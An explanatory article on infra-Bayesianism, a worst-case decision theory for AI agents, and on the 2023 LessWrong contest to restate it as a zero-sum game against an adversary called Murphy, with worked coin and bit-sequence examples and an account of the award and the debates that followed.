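# The 2023 LessWrong contest to explain infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory

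## Infra-Bayesianism before the contest, 2020 to early 2023

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent should learn and decide in a world too complicated for it to describe in full. Each of a Bayesian agent's hypotheses gives an exact probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian agent instead uses sets of probability distributions as its hypotheses, and it plans for the worst distribution in the set. Vanessa Kosoy, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, began publishing the theory in August 2020 on LessWrong, a forum that many AI alignment researchers use. The posts drew much interest, but few people could follow them. In March 2023 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who writes on the forum as johnswentworth, offered $500 for an account of the theory in the language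 of two-player zero-sum games.

### A Bayesian agent and its regret

The theory grew out of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and seeing what happens. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, a post of May 2025, uses the example of a bird with three levers. At each step the bird steps on a lever, and either seeds fall out or nothing happens. A hidden mechanism fixes the odds for each lever. In general, an agent repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation, and its history is the record of both so far. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation for every history and next action. A policy is a rule for what the agent does after every possible history, such as "always step on lever 3" or "try each lever thirty times, then stay with the one that dropped seeds most often".

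The bird does not know the odds, so a Bayesian bird starts with a hypothesis class, which is the set of environments it can consider, and a prior, which assigns each a probability. After every step, it uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the hypotheses that made the result likely.

Regret is how much worse a policy does under a hypothesis than the best policy for that hypothesis. Suppose the levers release a seed 80%, 50% and 20% of the time. A bird that divides 90 steps equally among them gets 45 seeds on average. A bird that knew the odds would stay on the best lever and average 72, so the first bird's regret is 27 seeds. Exploring makes some regret unavoidable, but a bird that explores too little may settle on a worse lever, and then its regret grows for as long as it lives.

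If a Bayesian agent's prior gives the true environment any probability above zero, its predictions about what happens under the policy it actually follows are guaranteed to converge to the truth.

### When the truth lies outside the hypothesis class

That guarantee no longer holds if the prior doesn't include the true environment. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the opening post of the same series, illustrates this problem with a coin-flip example. An observer assumes that the flips are independent, that the coin has a fixed bias, and that all biases are equally likely. The chance of heads on the next flip is then (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). If the real sequence alternates between heads and tails, the estimate settles at one half, which misses the pattern but is a tolerable approximation.

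Now suppose the sequence runs 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, and so on, each run twice as long as the one before. After the four heads, the observer has seen 5 heads in 7 flips and puts the chance of another head at 6/9, or 67%, but the next eight flips are tails. After those eight tails, the estimate has fallen to 6/17, about 35%, and the next sixteen flips are heads. However much data the observer collects, at the end of every long run they give a probability of about two thirds to an outcome that does not appear at all in the next run.

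Learning theorists use the term non-realizability for this situation, in which the true environment is not in the agent's hypothesis class. Kosoy thinks an agent in the real world cannot avoid it. In March 2021 she told AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that an agent has to compute with all of its hypotheses, so each of them must take less computation than the agent itself. The agent is therefore "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space", and so is the world, which contains the agent and much else. The same problem arises when the world contains someone who can predict the agent. If Omega has a perfect model of Bob, Bob cannot also have a perfect model of Omega, because he would then have a perfect model of himself.

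A looser version of this argument, that a self-model would have to contain a model of itself, and so on forever, is weak because programs can print their own complete source code. The argument from limited computing power is better, though a reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* found a gap in it too. Suppose a learner must tell apart two functions on networks, one giving the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to one another, and the other the size of the largest group with no links among them. Both are very hard to compute in general, but the learner can tell them apart by asking for the answer on a network of n points with every link present, where the first function gives n and the second gives 1. So an agent can sometimes learn which hypothesis is true without being able to run it.

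Kosoy accepted this but thought it mostly immaterial. She replied that, outside contrived cases, it is extremely implausible that anyone could write down a hypothesis class that an agent can feasibly learn and that contains an exact description of the universe. She did not prove this, but it is hard to see what a counterexample the size of the physical world would look like.

### Credal sets, laws and the worst case

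Kosoy and Appel took their remedy from imprecise probability, which decision theorists and economists already used. Suppose a forecaster will say only that the chance of rain tomorrow is between 20% and 60%. A Bayesian has to turn this into a single number, perhaps 40%. With imprecise probability, the forecaster can keep the whole interval and treat no number in it as more likely than any other. The interval is a simple example of a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Closed" means that the set includes its edges, here 20% and 60%. "Convex" means that it includes every blend of its members, so a set that contains 20% and 60% must also contain 35%.

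An agent with a credal set cannot maximize its expected payoff, because it has many expected payoffs and no way to weigh them. Kosoy and Appel use the maximin rule, which chooses the option whose worst case is best. Suppose a walk with an umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, while a walk without one is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. At a 40% chance of rain, the walk without the umbrella is worth 6 on average, so the Bayesian leaves the umbrella at home. With the interval, the worst case is a 60% chance of rain, where that walk is worth only 4, so the maximin walker takes the umbrella. How cautious the agent is depends on how much its hypothesis rules out. If the forecaster had said 20% to 40%, the worst case would have been worth 6, and both would have left the umbrella at home.

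A full infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a law, which limits what the environment can do without fully specifying it. (The 2020 posts used the term "belief function".) Kosoy's standard example is an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0. The law consists of all the distributions that make those bits 0 with certainty. The odd-numbered bits can be anything, including a sequence that no program could compute. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked why a Bayesian could not average over all the distributions in such a set. Kosoy answered that the average is itself a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the odd-numbered bits. Even treating those bits as independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1 is an assumption that may be false.

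In the formal theory a law takes a policy and returns a credal set of distributions over histories. Write Λ for the law, π for the policy and U for the agent's payoff. Then

V(π, Λ) = the minimum of E[U] over the distributions in Λ(π)

is what the policy is worth under the law. Its regret is the largest value of V that any policy could reach under Λ, minus V(π, Λ). The demand for convexity costs nothing here, since blending distributions never produces an expected payoff lower than the lowest one already in the set.

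The agent still has a prior, but over laws. If the true environment obeys one of these laws, and the collection of laws is learnable, the agent eventually does about as well as if it had assumed that law from the start. Its prior only needs to include a correct partial description of the world, which is a far weaker requirement than including a correct full description.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the difference with a bet. Omega, an excellent predictor, has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no, and chooses which one to ask. A correct answer wins $1.10, a wrong one loses $1, and the bettor may refuse. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his reply has no influence on anything else, so he expects to gain at least 5 cents from every bet. But Omega asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one, and he would answer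 both correctly only one time in four, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average.

Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, leaves open how Omega chooses the question. For every way of betting, her credal set contains a distribution under which she loses money, and refusing is worth zero under all of them, so she refuses. Bob could avoid losing money by supposing that the question depends on how he will answer, but that is a strange picture of cause and effect. If the questions really were random, Ingrid would be passing up 5 cents a round by refusing, unless her prior also included a law saying they were random and she learned it.

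### Murphy and the vocabulary of games

Ingrid reasons as if someone were playing against her. Game theory models this kind of opposition as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and the first wins $1 from the second if the coins match and pays $1 otherwise. If the first player always shows heads, an opponent who knows this will win every round. A mixed strategy picks among actions at random with fixed probabilities, and a player who shows heads at random half the time breaks even on average against any opponent. The value of a game is the expected payoff that the first player can guarantee when both players may mix, which in matching pennies is zero.

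The theory included something close to such a game from its first post, Diffractor and Vanessa's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. The post gives the name "Murphy" to "whatever force is picking the worst-case environment". The agent chooses a policy, and Murphy sees it and then picks the worst environment for the agent that the law allows. The agent does not have to believe that the world is hostile. The maximin value is a lower bound on its expected payoff, and it does better than that if the world is not hostile.

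Appel and Kosoy used only deterministic policies. An agent that wants to toss a coin has to do so through an action, such as calling a random number generator. The generator is part of the environment, so it may be biased or open to inspection. They had in mind cases like a nanobot too small to carry a good generator, or an opponent who can see the probabilities an agent is using but not the outcome of the toss.

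Still, the theory itself was written in terms of measure theory and functional analysis. The game with Murphy was a vivid way to describe a minimum, and Appel and Kosoy listed game theory only among the subjects for later posts.

### The 2020 posts and their readers

Appel originally planned only to gather Kosoy's scattered notes on "incomplete models" into one short write-up. The details did not work, Kosoy found a more general object that did, and the project took five months. By their account, almost all the ideas and theorems were Kosoy's, and Appel filled out the proof sketches and wrote the text. They warned readers that nobody could get through it in one sitting, and they set up a group on a chat server to read it together.

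LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page, an index of posts on the subject, gives estimated reading times of 13 minutes for the introduction, 25 and 39 minutes for the two main posts, and a total of 147 minutes for five further posts of proofs. These posts, published on 26 and 27 August 2020, would take nearly three and three-quarter hours to read at that pace, and few people could read this kind of mathematics so quickly. Much of the length came from objects more general than credal sets, which the theory required for a consistent way to update on evidence. Three more long instalments followed by April 2021.

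Adam Shimi published a guide, *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, in January 2021. He found the posts "really dense" and hard to understand fully, though he thought the intuitions behind them were very good. He attributed the difficulty to the theory's complexity and to links to earlier research that the posts mentioned only in passing or not at all. Readers who wanted every detail of his guide still needed between two hours and an afternoon to get through it.

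In March 2022, the alignment researcher Abram Demski advertised in *Job Offering* for someone who could master the mathematics of infra-Bayesianism and explain it afresh, with a textbook and exercises among the likely tasks. Demski thought the theory very promising, particularly because it could put bounds on bad decisions as well as bad predictions, but he saw a "communication problem". Several people had told him that they had given up on the posts. He had worked through the first three carefully and returned to his notes more than once, but still could not use the ideas with confidence. In *Infrabayesianism*, Rogers (2022) passed the advertisement on to a chat server for category theorists, remarking that frameworks like this one were accessible to only a few people.

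In the comments under the advertisement, one reader said that after a fresh attempt they still could not put into words what an inframeasure was. Another proposed a bounty. The reply was that few people would take on long, difficult work for the chance of a prize awarded on subjective judgement, and one commenter estimated that $50,000 to $100,000 might be needed. Kosoy mentioned a 2020 paper by Tian and colleagues on learning in zero-sum games, which she said could also be read as a regret bound for a class of infra-Bayesian problems. She had thus linked infra-Bayesianism to game theory a year before the contest, in a remark addressed to people who already knew it. Demski did find someone to hire.

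Thomas Larsen published another explanation in May 2022. It starts with a world of two bits and introduces Murphy only after explaining the sets of distributions. *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, by Appel (Diffractor), Jack Parker and Connall Garrod, followed in September 2022, on the principle that students can learn only so much by reading. Appel wrote the problems so that readers could invent most of the basic theory themselves, and Parker, Garrod and Larsen added definitions, proof sketches and commentary. The exercises lead up to one central theorem about inframeasures, which Appel admitted was rather distant from much of the later work. A video series for beginners came out the same month.

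David Matolcsi came to the theory as a trainee in SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers. On 28 February 2023 he published *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, which sets aside most of the formalism and examines what the theory can prove about an agent's performance that older learning theory could not. He also published a mostly critical review of the theory that day. Kosoy estimated at the time that three people in the world fully understood the 2020 posts.

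## The contest of March 2023 and its proposed translation

John Wentworth announced the contest in a post called *$500 Bounty/Contest*, which LessWrong's index dates to 25 March 2023. He began with his best guess at how infra-Bayesianism works. Someone who wants an agent that reasons more or less like a Bayesian but also has worst-case guarantees can model it as a Bayesian who thinks that its environment contains an adversary. The adversary chooses the worst values for whatever the guarantees should cover. The agent and the adversary are then playing an ordinary zero-sum game, so everything game theorists know about such games applies.

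Wentworth complained that Kosoy and Appel had used the "unnecessarily-abstract language of measure theory and convex sets" and had rederived a good deal of game theory without mentioning it. He had almost no interest in the measure theory, and wanted someone to put infra-Bayesianism into the language of games and explain how the game concepts matched the ones in the existing posts. The write-up was to cover as many of the main definitions and results as possible. He wanted it to state each result in game terms, explain what it meant, and perhaps note whether game theorists already had a theorem that served the same purpose.

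### The sample translation

Wentworth wrote a three-paragraph sample to show what he had in mind. He described an infra-Bayesian agent as "just an ordinary Bayesian game-theoretic agent" that models itself and its environment as a two-player zero-sum game. He wrote that the existing posts contain this game only implicitly, in the problem that the agent's policy solves.

The agent chooses a policy π, and the adversary chooses an environment e from a set B. An environment here is a function that takes a policy and returns a probability distribution, so e(π) is the distribution over histories that results when the agent follows π in e. With U for the agent's payoff, the agent's problem is

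max over π of (min over e in B of E[U] under e(π)).

The agent maximizes and the adversary minimizes, so this is the maximin rule again. If Λ(π) is the set of all e(π) with e in B, the inner minimum is V(π, Λ). Diffractor and Vanessa started from the same rule in 2020, with Murphy as the adversary, so up to this point the translation changes little except the names.

In the sample, Wentworth derived the convexity of B from the adversary's freedom to randomize. If the adversary can pick either of two environments, it can also pick between them at random, with any probabilities, and the agent then faces a blend of the two. B therefore contains every blend of its members, so it is convex. Wentworth thought that much of the theory's mathematical tractability came from this property.

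Other researchers had made the same link from the opposite side, well before infra-Bayesianism existed. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, studied an agent who plays against a bookie, where the bookie picks a distribution from a set. They found it strange to imagine the bookie choosing at random, and pointed out that with a convex set he never needs to, because the random mixture is already in the set and he can pick it directly. Earlier, Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, had analysed worst-case decisions of this kind as a zero-sum game between a "Decision Maker" and "Nature". Wentworth therefore had good reason to think that worst-case choice over a set of distributions could be written as a game.

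### A coin with an uncertain bias

For example, suppose a coin lands heads with a chance p between 0.4 and 0.7. The agent calls heads or tails, and wins 1 if the call is correct and 0 if it is not. If the agent always calls heads, the worst case is p = 0.4, where it wins 0.4 on average. If it always calls tails, the worst case is p = 0.7, where it wins 0.3 on average.

Now let the agent call heads with chance q. Its expected payoff is

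qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

When q is one half, this equals 0.5 for every p, so the agent can guarantee 0.5 by calling at random. No other q guarantees as much. If the agent favours heads (q above one half), the adversary sets p = 0.4 and the payoff is 0.6 − 0.2q, which is below 0.5. If the agent favours tails (q below one half), the adversary sets p = 0.7 and the payoff is 0.3 + 0.4q, which is also below 0.5.

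The adversary can hold the agent to 0.5 by setting p = 0.5, because every way of calling then wins half the time. The agent can also guarantee itself at least 0.5, so 0.5 is the value of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two guarantees are always equal when each player has finitely many actions and may randomize among them, a result called the minimax theorem. So neither player loses anything by announcing its probabilities first, if it chooses them optimally.

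The guarantees can differ if one side cannot mix. Suppose the adversary has just two coins, one with p = 0.4 and one with p = 0.7, and cannot choose between them at random. An agent that must commit first still gets 0.5, by calling at random. An agent that sees the adversary's choice first does better, because it can call tails on the 0.4 coin and win 0.6, or heads on the 0.7 coin and win 0.7. The adversary's best choice is the 0.4 coin, so the agent gets 0.6.

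If the adversary may mix again, the gap closes. It uses the 0.4 coin two times in three and the 0.7 coin one time in three. Heads then comes up with chance 2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 0.7 = 0.5, and the agent again wins 0.5 on average. This is a numerical example of Wentworth's convexity argument, but it works only if the agent can't see which coin the adversary has drawn, a condition he left out. An agent that could see the coin would call tails on the 0.4 coin and heads on the 0.7 coin, and would win about 0.63 on average.

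It also matters whether the agent's call is secret. Suppose the adversary hears each call before choosing p, and sets p to 0.4 for heads and 0.7 for tails. Calling at random now wins 0.35 on average, and the agent's best policy is to call heads every time, which wins 0.4. The coin's possible biases and the payoffs are the same as before, but the agent can guarantee a fifth less because the adversary knows more. A translation therefore has to specify what each player sees before choosing, as well as that the game is zero-sum.

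### What the adversary knows, and when

Wentworth's sample answers part of this. Since the adversary minimizes for each policy separately, it in effect knows the policy before it picks an environment. But he did not say whether the agent may use a mixed strategy, which would raise its payoff in the coin game from 0.4 to 0.5. Both players may mix in a standard zero-sum game, but the 2020 theory allows the agent only deterministic policies. An agent that can only "always call heads" or "always call tails" gets 0.4. To reach 0.5, it needs a random number generator in its environment and a law under which the generator is fair and the coin does not depend on its output.

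The same issue affects what the set B should contain. Diffractor and Vanessa imagined two environments, one that always gives outcome 0 and one that always gives outcome 1, whatever the agent does. They then considered adding a "chameleon environment", in which action 0 leads to outcome 0 and action 1 leads to outcome 1. For an agent that simply takes action 0, the chameleon behaves like the environment that always gives 0, and for one that simply takes action 1, it behaves like the environment that always gives 1, so adding it changes nothing that either agent could notice. This was one of their reasons for replacing sets of environments with functions from policies to sets of distributions.

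In the coin game, the chameleon is an environment where p is 0.4 if the agent calls heads and 0.7 if it calls tails. It makes no difference to an agent with a fixed call. But an agent that secretly tosses its own coin gets 0.5 against any fixed p and only 0.35 against the chameleon. So two sets that Appel and Kosoy would treat as the same hypothesis can be different games if the agent can randomize. Kosoy's later game, in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), gives the adversary a separate set of distributions for each option the agent can choose.

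Timing also matters when the agent learns something before it acts. Grünwald and Halpern argued that to fully specify a game with a set of distributions and an adversary, one must also say when the adversary chooses. In one of their examples, the agent has to predict a bit Y, which is 1 with probability 2/3, after seeing another bit, X. The set of distributions allows every possible relationship between X and Y.

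If the bookie must choose the relationship before anyone sees X, the agent does best to ignore X and always predict 1, which is wrong a third of the time. If the bookie chooses after both have seen X, he can pick a relationship that pairs that value of X with any value of Y he likes. The agent can then do no better than predict at random, which is wrong half the time. Seeing X leaves the agent worse off because the bookie sees it too and can make more use of it.

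Wentworth's formula matches the case where the bookie chooses early, because its adversary, like Murphy in the 2020 posts, picks one environment for the agent's whole life. A translation that let Murphy choose again after every observation would describe a different and usually more pessimistic agent.

### In what sense the agent is a Bayesian

The part of Wentworth's guess that calls the agent an "ordinary Bayesian" needs more care than the part about the game. An ordinary Bayesian would assign probabilities even to what the adversary will do. In the coin game the natural belief is p = 0.5, since that is the adversary's best choice. But a Bayesian who believes this expects to win half the time whatever it calls, so it might as well call tails every time. If p were really 0.7, it would then win only 30% of the time. The guarantee comes from calling at random, which the belief does not lead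 the agent to do.

In other games, the belief alone is enough to determine the best choice. Grünwald and Dawid examined one where the decision maker announces a probability for each outcome and receives a penalty of −log q, where q is the probability announced for the outcome that occurs. With the same coin, the adversary's best choice is again p = 0.5, the least predictable coin in the range. A Bayesian who believes in that coin has only one best announcement, 50% for each side, which is also what the cautious player announces. The penalty is then log 2 however the coin lands. A translator could therefore keep Wentworth's description for some games, but would have to add a rule for breaking ties in others.

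Infra-Bayesianism keeps one Bayesian element that Wentworth's sample leaves out, the prior over laws. In game terms, chance first draws a law according to the prior, and the adversary then picks the worst member of that law. The agent does not know which law chance has drawn. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to the law that p is between 0.4 and 0.7 and to a law that p is exactly 0.9. Always calling heads is worth 0.4 under the first law and 0.9 under the second, or 0.65 on average, while calling at random is worth 0.5 under both. The agent therefore calls heads every time, although it would call at random under the first law alone.

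This averaging also answers a reader's 2020 comment under Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction, which raised the worry that a worst-case planner at a gambling machine would think only about the meteor that might hit it at any moment. The reply was that if the agent assigns 95% probability to the machine working normally and 5% to a law under which anything may happen, the second law gives every action the same low score, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The worry is justified if the agent has no probabilities for the meteor, and another reader pointed out that such an agent would spend much of its time saying goodbye.

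### The rules and the prize pool

Wentworth held a contest rather than offering a simple bounty mainly because he feared that some well-meaning person would write something quite unlike what he wanted and expect to be paid. He would then have to explain at length what was wrong with it or pay anyway. He therefore asked entrants to publish their explanations on LessWrong by the end of April and message him, and said he would divide the money by his own "highly-subjective judgement". Entrants who finished early might get feedback, but he didn't promise it.

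He also entered his three-paragraph sample in the contest as a baseline. If no other entry added anything of value to it, the sample would win and he would pay nobody. This ruled out a prize for merely restating that the agent maximizes and Murphy minimizes.

People who thought Wentworth was wrong could also win. He offered prize money for an explanation of how core parts of the theory differ from a two-player zero-sum game, and what follows from the differences. This was sensible because his translation was a guess, and anyone who knew the theory well enough to refute it would otherwise have had little reason to enter.

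He thought $500 was probably too little for the work involved and invited others to contribute. Four readers pledged $200, $500, $200 and $80, bringing the pool to $1,480. The last had first offered $50, then raised it to $80, the amount they were usually willing to pay for an excellent explanation of a piece of mathematics. The pool was still far smaller than the bounty a commenter under Demski's job advertisement had thought might be needed.

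One donor soon had doubts, having heard from someone who had looked closely at infra-Bayesianism that it might not be very insightful. The donor kept the pledge but now expected to learn that the theory was just game theory in general, with nothing new to add. Wentworth's own guess was similar, but the donor saw this outcome as bad news. A perfect translation would make infra-Bayesianism much easier to understand, but it might also give readers less reason to study it.

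Another commenter was more encouraging, reporting that Kosoy had once said in person that the game-theoretic view "basically works" and that she had a result somewhere about the equivalence. The remark carries some weight because Kosoy knew the theory best, but it was second-hand, and the commenter did not say what the result was or whether the agent in it could use mixed strategies. Another reader asked Wentworth whether he wanted to see any particular results derived from the game.

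## The winning entry, the award and later explanations

David Matolcsi published his entry, *A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism*, on 26 April 2023, four days before the deadline. It is mostly a shorter version of *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, which he had written two months earlier. Most of the argument concerns an agent that has to predict a sequence of bits, first with classical hypotheses and then with laws.

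### A sequence outside the hypothesis class

The agent guesses each bit before it appears. A wrong guess adds 1 to its loss and a right one adds nothing. The agent runs for so long that mistakes made while learning hardly count. Its hypotheses are finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of internal states, move between them (perhaps at random) and output a bit at each step.

The real sequence has a 1 at every square-free position and a 0 everywhere else. A number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it, so 4, 8, 9 and 12 are not square-free, and the sequence begins 1110 1110 0110. Every fourth bit is 0 because every multiple of 4 is divisible by a square, and a person would soon notice this pattern.

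A classical agent may never notice. Any policy that has low regret on all the finite-state machines can be modified so that, as long as the bits so far match the square-free sequence exactly, it guesses 0 at square-free positions and 1 at the others. On the real sequence this exception always applies, so every guess is wrong.

Yet the exception causes almost no loss under the agent's own hypotheses. A finite-state machine without randomness can't match the square-free sequence forever, because its output must eventually repeat and the sequence never does. If the sequence repeated every T steps, a 1 at position n would mean 1s at n + T, n + 2T and so on, but for any prime p that does not divide T, one of those positions is a multiple of p², where the sequence has a 0. A machine with randomness can match the sequence by luck for a while, but the chance that it keeps doing so shrinks to zero.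 So under every hypothesis the match eventually breaks and the agent returns to its good policy. A machine with more states can delay this for longer, but in the definition of learning the machine is fixed before the agent's lifetime grows, so the delay becomes negligible.

Matolcsi admitted that nobody would expect a real agent to fail in this way. He argued that an agent's low regret inside its hypothesis class proves nothing about how it will do outside that class. A pattern may be natural in the real world and still be nearly impossible under every hypothesis the agent has. A little noise in the sequence would not necessarily help, since the exception can be written to tolerate some deviations.

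A classical agent with a much larger hypothesis class does better. Matolcsi cites a 2011 proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about Solomonoff induction, which predicts with a prior over all computable sequences. If every even-numbered bit of a sequence is the same, Solomonoff induction learns to predict those bits, whatever the odd-numbered bits are. But no computer can run Solomonoff induction, so the result does not help an agent with limited computing power.

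### What low regret against Murphy guarantees

Matolcsi's infra-Bayesian agent also uses finite-state machines, but in some of their states Murphy can choose which bit to show. In the others, he has to show the bit that the machine prescribes. For example, a machine can represent the law "every fourth bit is 0", which leaves the other bits unrestricted. Kosoy had proved that an agent can have low regret against every law in a broad family of this kind.

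An agent that always guesses 0 under the law "every fourth bit is 0" gets at least a quarter of its guesses right, whatever Murphy does. No policy can guarantee more, because Murphy foresees each guess and shows the opposite bit whenever the law allows. An agent with low regret against this law must therefore get at least about a quarter right however Murphy plays, including when he shows the square-free sequence, which obeys the law. Such an agent cannot have the exception that made every guess wrong.

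The same argument applies to any sequence with a 0 in every fourth position, even if the agent has no hypothesis that describes the other bits.

However, the guarantee does not specify which guesses will be right. Matolcsi pointed out that a low-regret agent could still respond to the square-free sequence by guessing 1 every time, and so get every fourth bit wrong. This agent would be right about 60.8% of the time, because that is the share of whole numbers that are square-free (exactly 6/π²). Murphy has no reason to show it that sequence when he could hold it to a quarter, so always guessing 1 there does not increase its regret.

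Matolcsi was only moderately satisfied with this and thought it would be more natural to prove that the agent learns the fourth bits. Kosoy did not see a defect because, by his account, she cares about how well the agent achieves its goals overall and sees particular actions only as means to that. She also commented that a wrong guess on a fourth bit might make other bits easier to guess. That cannot happen here, since the square-free sequence does not react to guesses, but an agent that considers environments that do react cannot rule it out in advance.

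### Whether Murphy foresees a random guess

In Matolcsi's story the agent starts by guessing at random, finds that it is sometimes right, and infers that something is constraining Murphy. A commenter asked whether this assumes that Murphy knows how the agent generates its random numbers, and what would justify that. In the longer post Murphy chooses after the agent has acted, so he knows what it guessed. Diffractor and Vanessa likewise made the random number generator part of the environment. The inference depends on Murphy knowing the guesses, because otherwise random guessing would be right half the time even if no law constrained him, and the agent would learn nothing from its successes.

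The assumption also affects the guarantee, by an amount that Matolcsi did not calculate. Suppose Murphy knows the agent's probabilities but not how each random choice will come out. The agent can guess 0 on every fourth bit and toss a fair coin for the rest, which gives it an expected share of

1/4 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 1/4 + 3/8 = 5/8

of guesses right. Murphy can hold it to that by tossing a fair coin for every bit he is free to choose. The guarantee is then 62.5%, and an agent that always guesses 1 on the square-free sequence falls just short of it, at 60.8%. Murphy would gain by showing that sequence, so low regret now rules the habit out.

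The table gives the guarantee for three laws. The last one fixes 12 of every 36 bits.

| Law | Murphy foresees each guess | Murphy knows only the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0% | 50% |
| Every fourth bit is 0 | 25% | 62.5% |
| Every fourth and every ninth bit is 0 | 33.3% | 66.7% |

Even when Murphy knows only the probabilities, the agent may still get the fourth bits wrong. If it guessed 0 on multiples of 9 that are not multiples of 4, and 1 everywhere else, it would be wrong on every fourth bit and still be right 69.1% of the time. Kosoy did not hide the agent's random choices from Murphy because, as she wrote under the longer post, hiding them would take away at least part of the theory's ability to handle problems like Newcomb's, in which a predictor foresees what the agent will do.

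### How detailed the laws must be

Matolcsi doubted that an agent can learn one simple regularity, such as that a hot stove burns, without assuming anything about the rest of the world. The longer post explains his doubt using a version of the prediction problem in which the bits themselves matter to the agent.

Suppose a bad action loses the agent 1 point per turn, and every 1 in the sequence loses it c points, whatever it does. Murphy can trick the agent into the bad action only by showing the square-free sequence, in which 60.8% of the bits are 1. The law "every fourth bit is 0" would let him show a sequence with 75%. The trick therefore gains him 1 point per turn and loses him about 0.14c, so he benefits only if c is below about 7. If c is higher, Murphy would never try it, and low regret no longer protects the agent if the square-free sequence does turn up. Under the law "every fourth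 and every ninth bit is 0", he could show only 66.7%, and the protection lasts until c is about 17. The agent therefore needs more detailed laws when it cares more about things it has no law for.

Matolcsi also told this as a story. An agent has learned that the stove always burns its hand. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket, which together it values more than an unburnt hand. None of its laws explains why Murphy would allow such luck, so it has no guarantee for this situation and may touch the stove.

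Matolcsi could not find a suitable averaging period for an obvious remedy, a law that limits how bad everything else can be on average. If the law uses a fixed period, longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will break it. If the period is the agent's whole life, the law depends on how long that life is, and the agent may not be able to test it in time. For example, to test a law that stoves turn things to gold after burning the agent for half its life, the agent would have to spend half its life touching stoves.

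Kosoy replied that the agent touches the stove because it is exploring, and that early chemists must have looked just as foolish. Matolcsi answered that this agent had already burned itself many times. Kosoy then agreed with Matolcsi that the theorems' guarantee of low regret does not rule out touching the stove, though she thought a natural learning algorithm would touch it only if some plausible hypothesis implied that doing so might be beneficial. In the same thread she tried to define a stricter standard but withdrew it, because two laws can both be true of the world while no policy is optimal for both. She tentatively concluded that an agent with rich enough hypotheses may have to touch the stove now and then.

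### The award

Wentworth announced the result on 9 May 2023. No entry had done exactly what he asked for, but he thought Matolcsi's achieved most of it with a fraction of the work. He awarded it 75% of the $1,480 pool, or $1,110. He did not say how many entries he had received or what would happen to the other $370.

He called it the best conceptual explanation of the core ideas he had seen, and the only introduction to present them in a framework substantially different from the original. After reading it, he felt he had a decent intuitive idea of what infra-Bayesianism does and does not do, and roughly why. He thought it mainly lacked a link between the concepts and the mathematics, but considered the omission reasonable.

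That seems a fair assessment of the entry as an explanation, but its translation into game theory was less complete than 75% suggests. Matolcsi made Murphy a player with a goal, knowledge and constraints, and used him to prove something about the agent, which Wentworth's own sample had not done. But he did not write down the game, discuss mixed strategies, or match the theory's results with existing theorems in game theory.

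### The dispute over results

Wentworth had also asked for the theory's major results, but Matolcsi wrote that he did not know of many "major high-level results". He knew of no strong results about non-realizability, the theory's main concern, beyond examples like the one with every fourth bit. He also knew of no actual results from infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy's attempt to formalize how an agent reasons about a physical world that contains it.

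Kosoy linked to a summary of the theory's results and called the remark about physicalism unfair, since the original article contained theorems, though not major ones. Matolcsi conceded that he had been somewhat unfair, but distinguished between internal and external results. In complex analysis, Cauchy's integral formula is an internal result because it is about the theory's own objects. The proof of the prime number theorem is external because mathematicians cared about prime numbers before complex analysis existed. Matolcsi counted three of the five results in Kosoy's summary as internal and one, on Newcomb's problem, as external, and said he did not understand the fifth. He thought many people overestimated the number of external results. A group of young researchers had even asked him whether they could already combine competing scientific theories in a single infra-Bayesian model.

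Kosoy answered that what counts as external depends on the problem one starts with. Her problem was to create a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Infra-Bayesianism was supposed to be part of that theory, so even its simplest regret bounds might be steps towards it. She imagined a regret bound so strong that any algorithm satisfying it would have to be close to general intelligence, and asked whether that would still be internal. If only results with direct uses in existing AI systems counted as external, she was comfortable with a research programme that produced no external results for a long time.

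She was right that the boundary depends on the problem. But her example was a theorem nobody had proved, while Matolcsi was describing what existed in 2023. His description was more useful to someone deciding whether to learn the theory.

More broadly, Matolcsi doubted that anyone could find laws detailed enough to give good guarantees and still simple enough for a real agent. He left these doubts for *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism*, published the same day as the longer post. The review has 109 points in LessWrong's index, compared with 9 for the longer post.

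On the day he entered, he also published an objection based on Murphy's pessimism. Suppose an agent thinks that a second exact copy of someone's suffering adds little to the harm of the first. If it also assumes the worst about every place it cannot see, it will conclude that any suffering it might cause already exists there in countless copies, so causing it once more hardly matters. It would then torture someone to get a child an ice cream. Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent's laws allow anything to be simulated somewhere, as they do in infra-Bayesian physicalism.

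### Explanations after the contest

On 1 August 2023 a LessWrong user called Lorxus posted *Untangling Infrabayesianism*, with a link to a 28-page PDF. Lorxus described it as the kind of first draft that might have served as a minimal submission to the bounty. Lorxus replaced much of the notation of the 2020 posts and promised a dictionary between the two notations at the end. The PDF still requires topology, linear algebra and some measure theory. In the comments, a reader who knew only some linear algebra asked whether all the heavy mathematics was necessary, and another wanted a single-page introduction.

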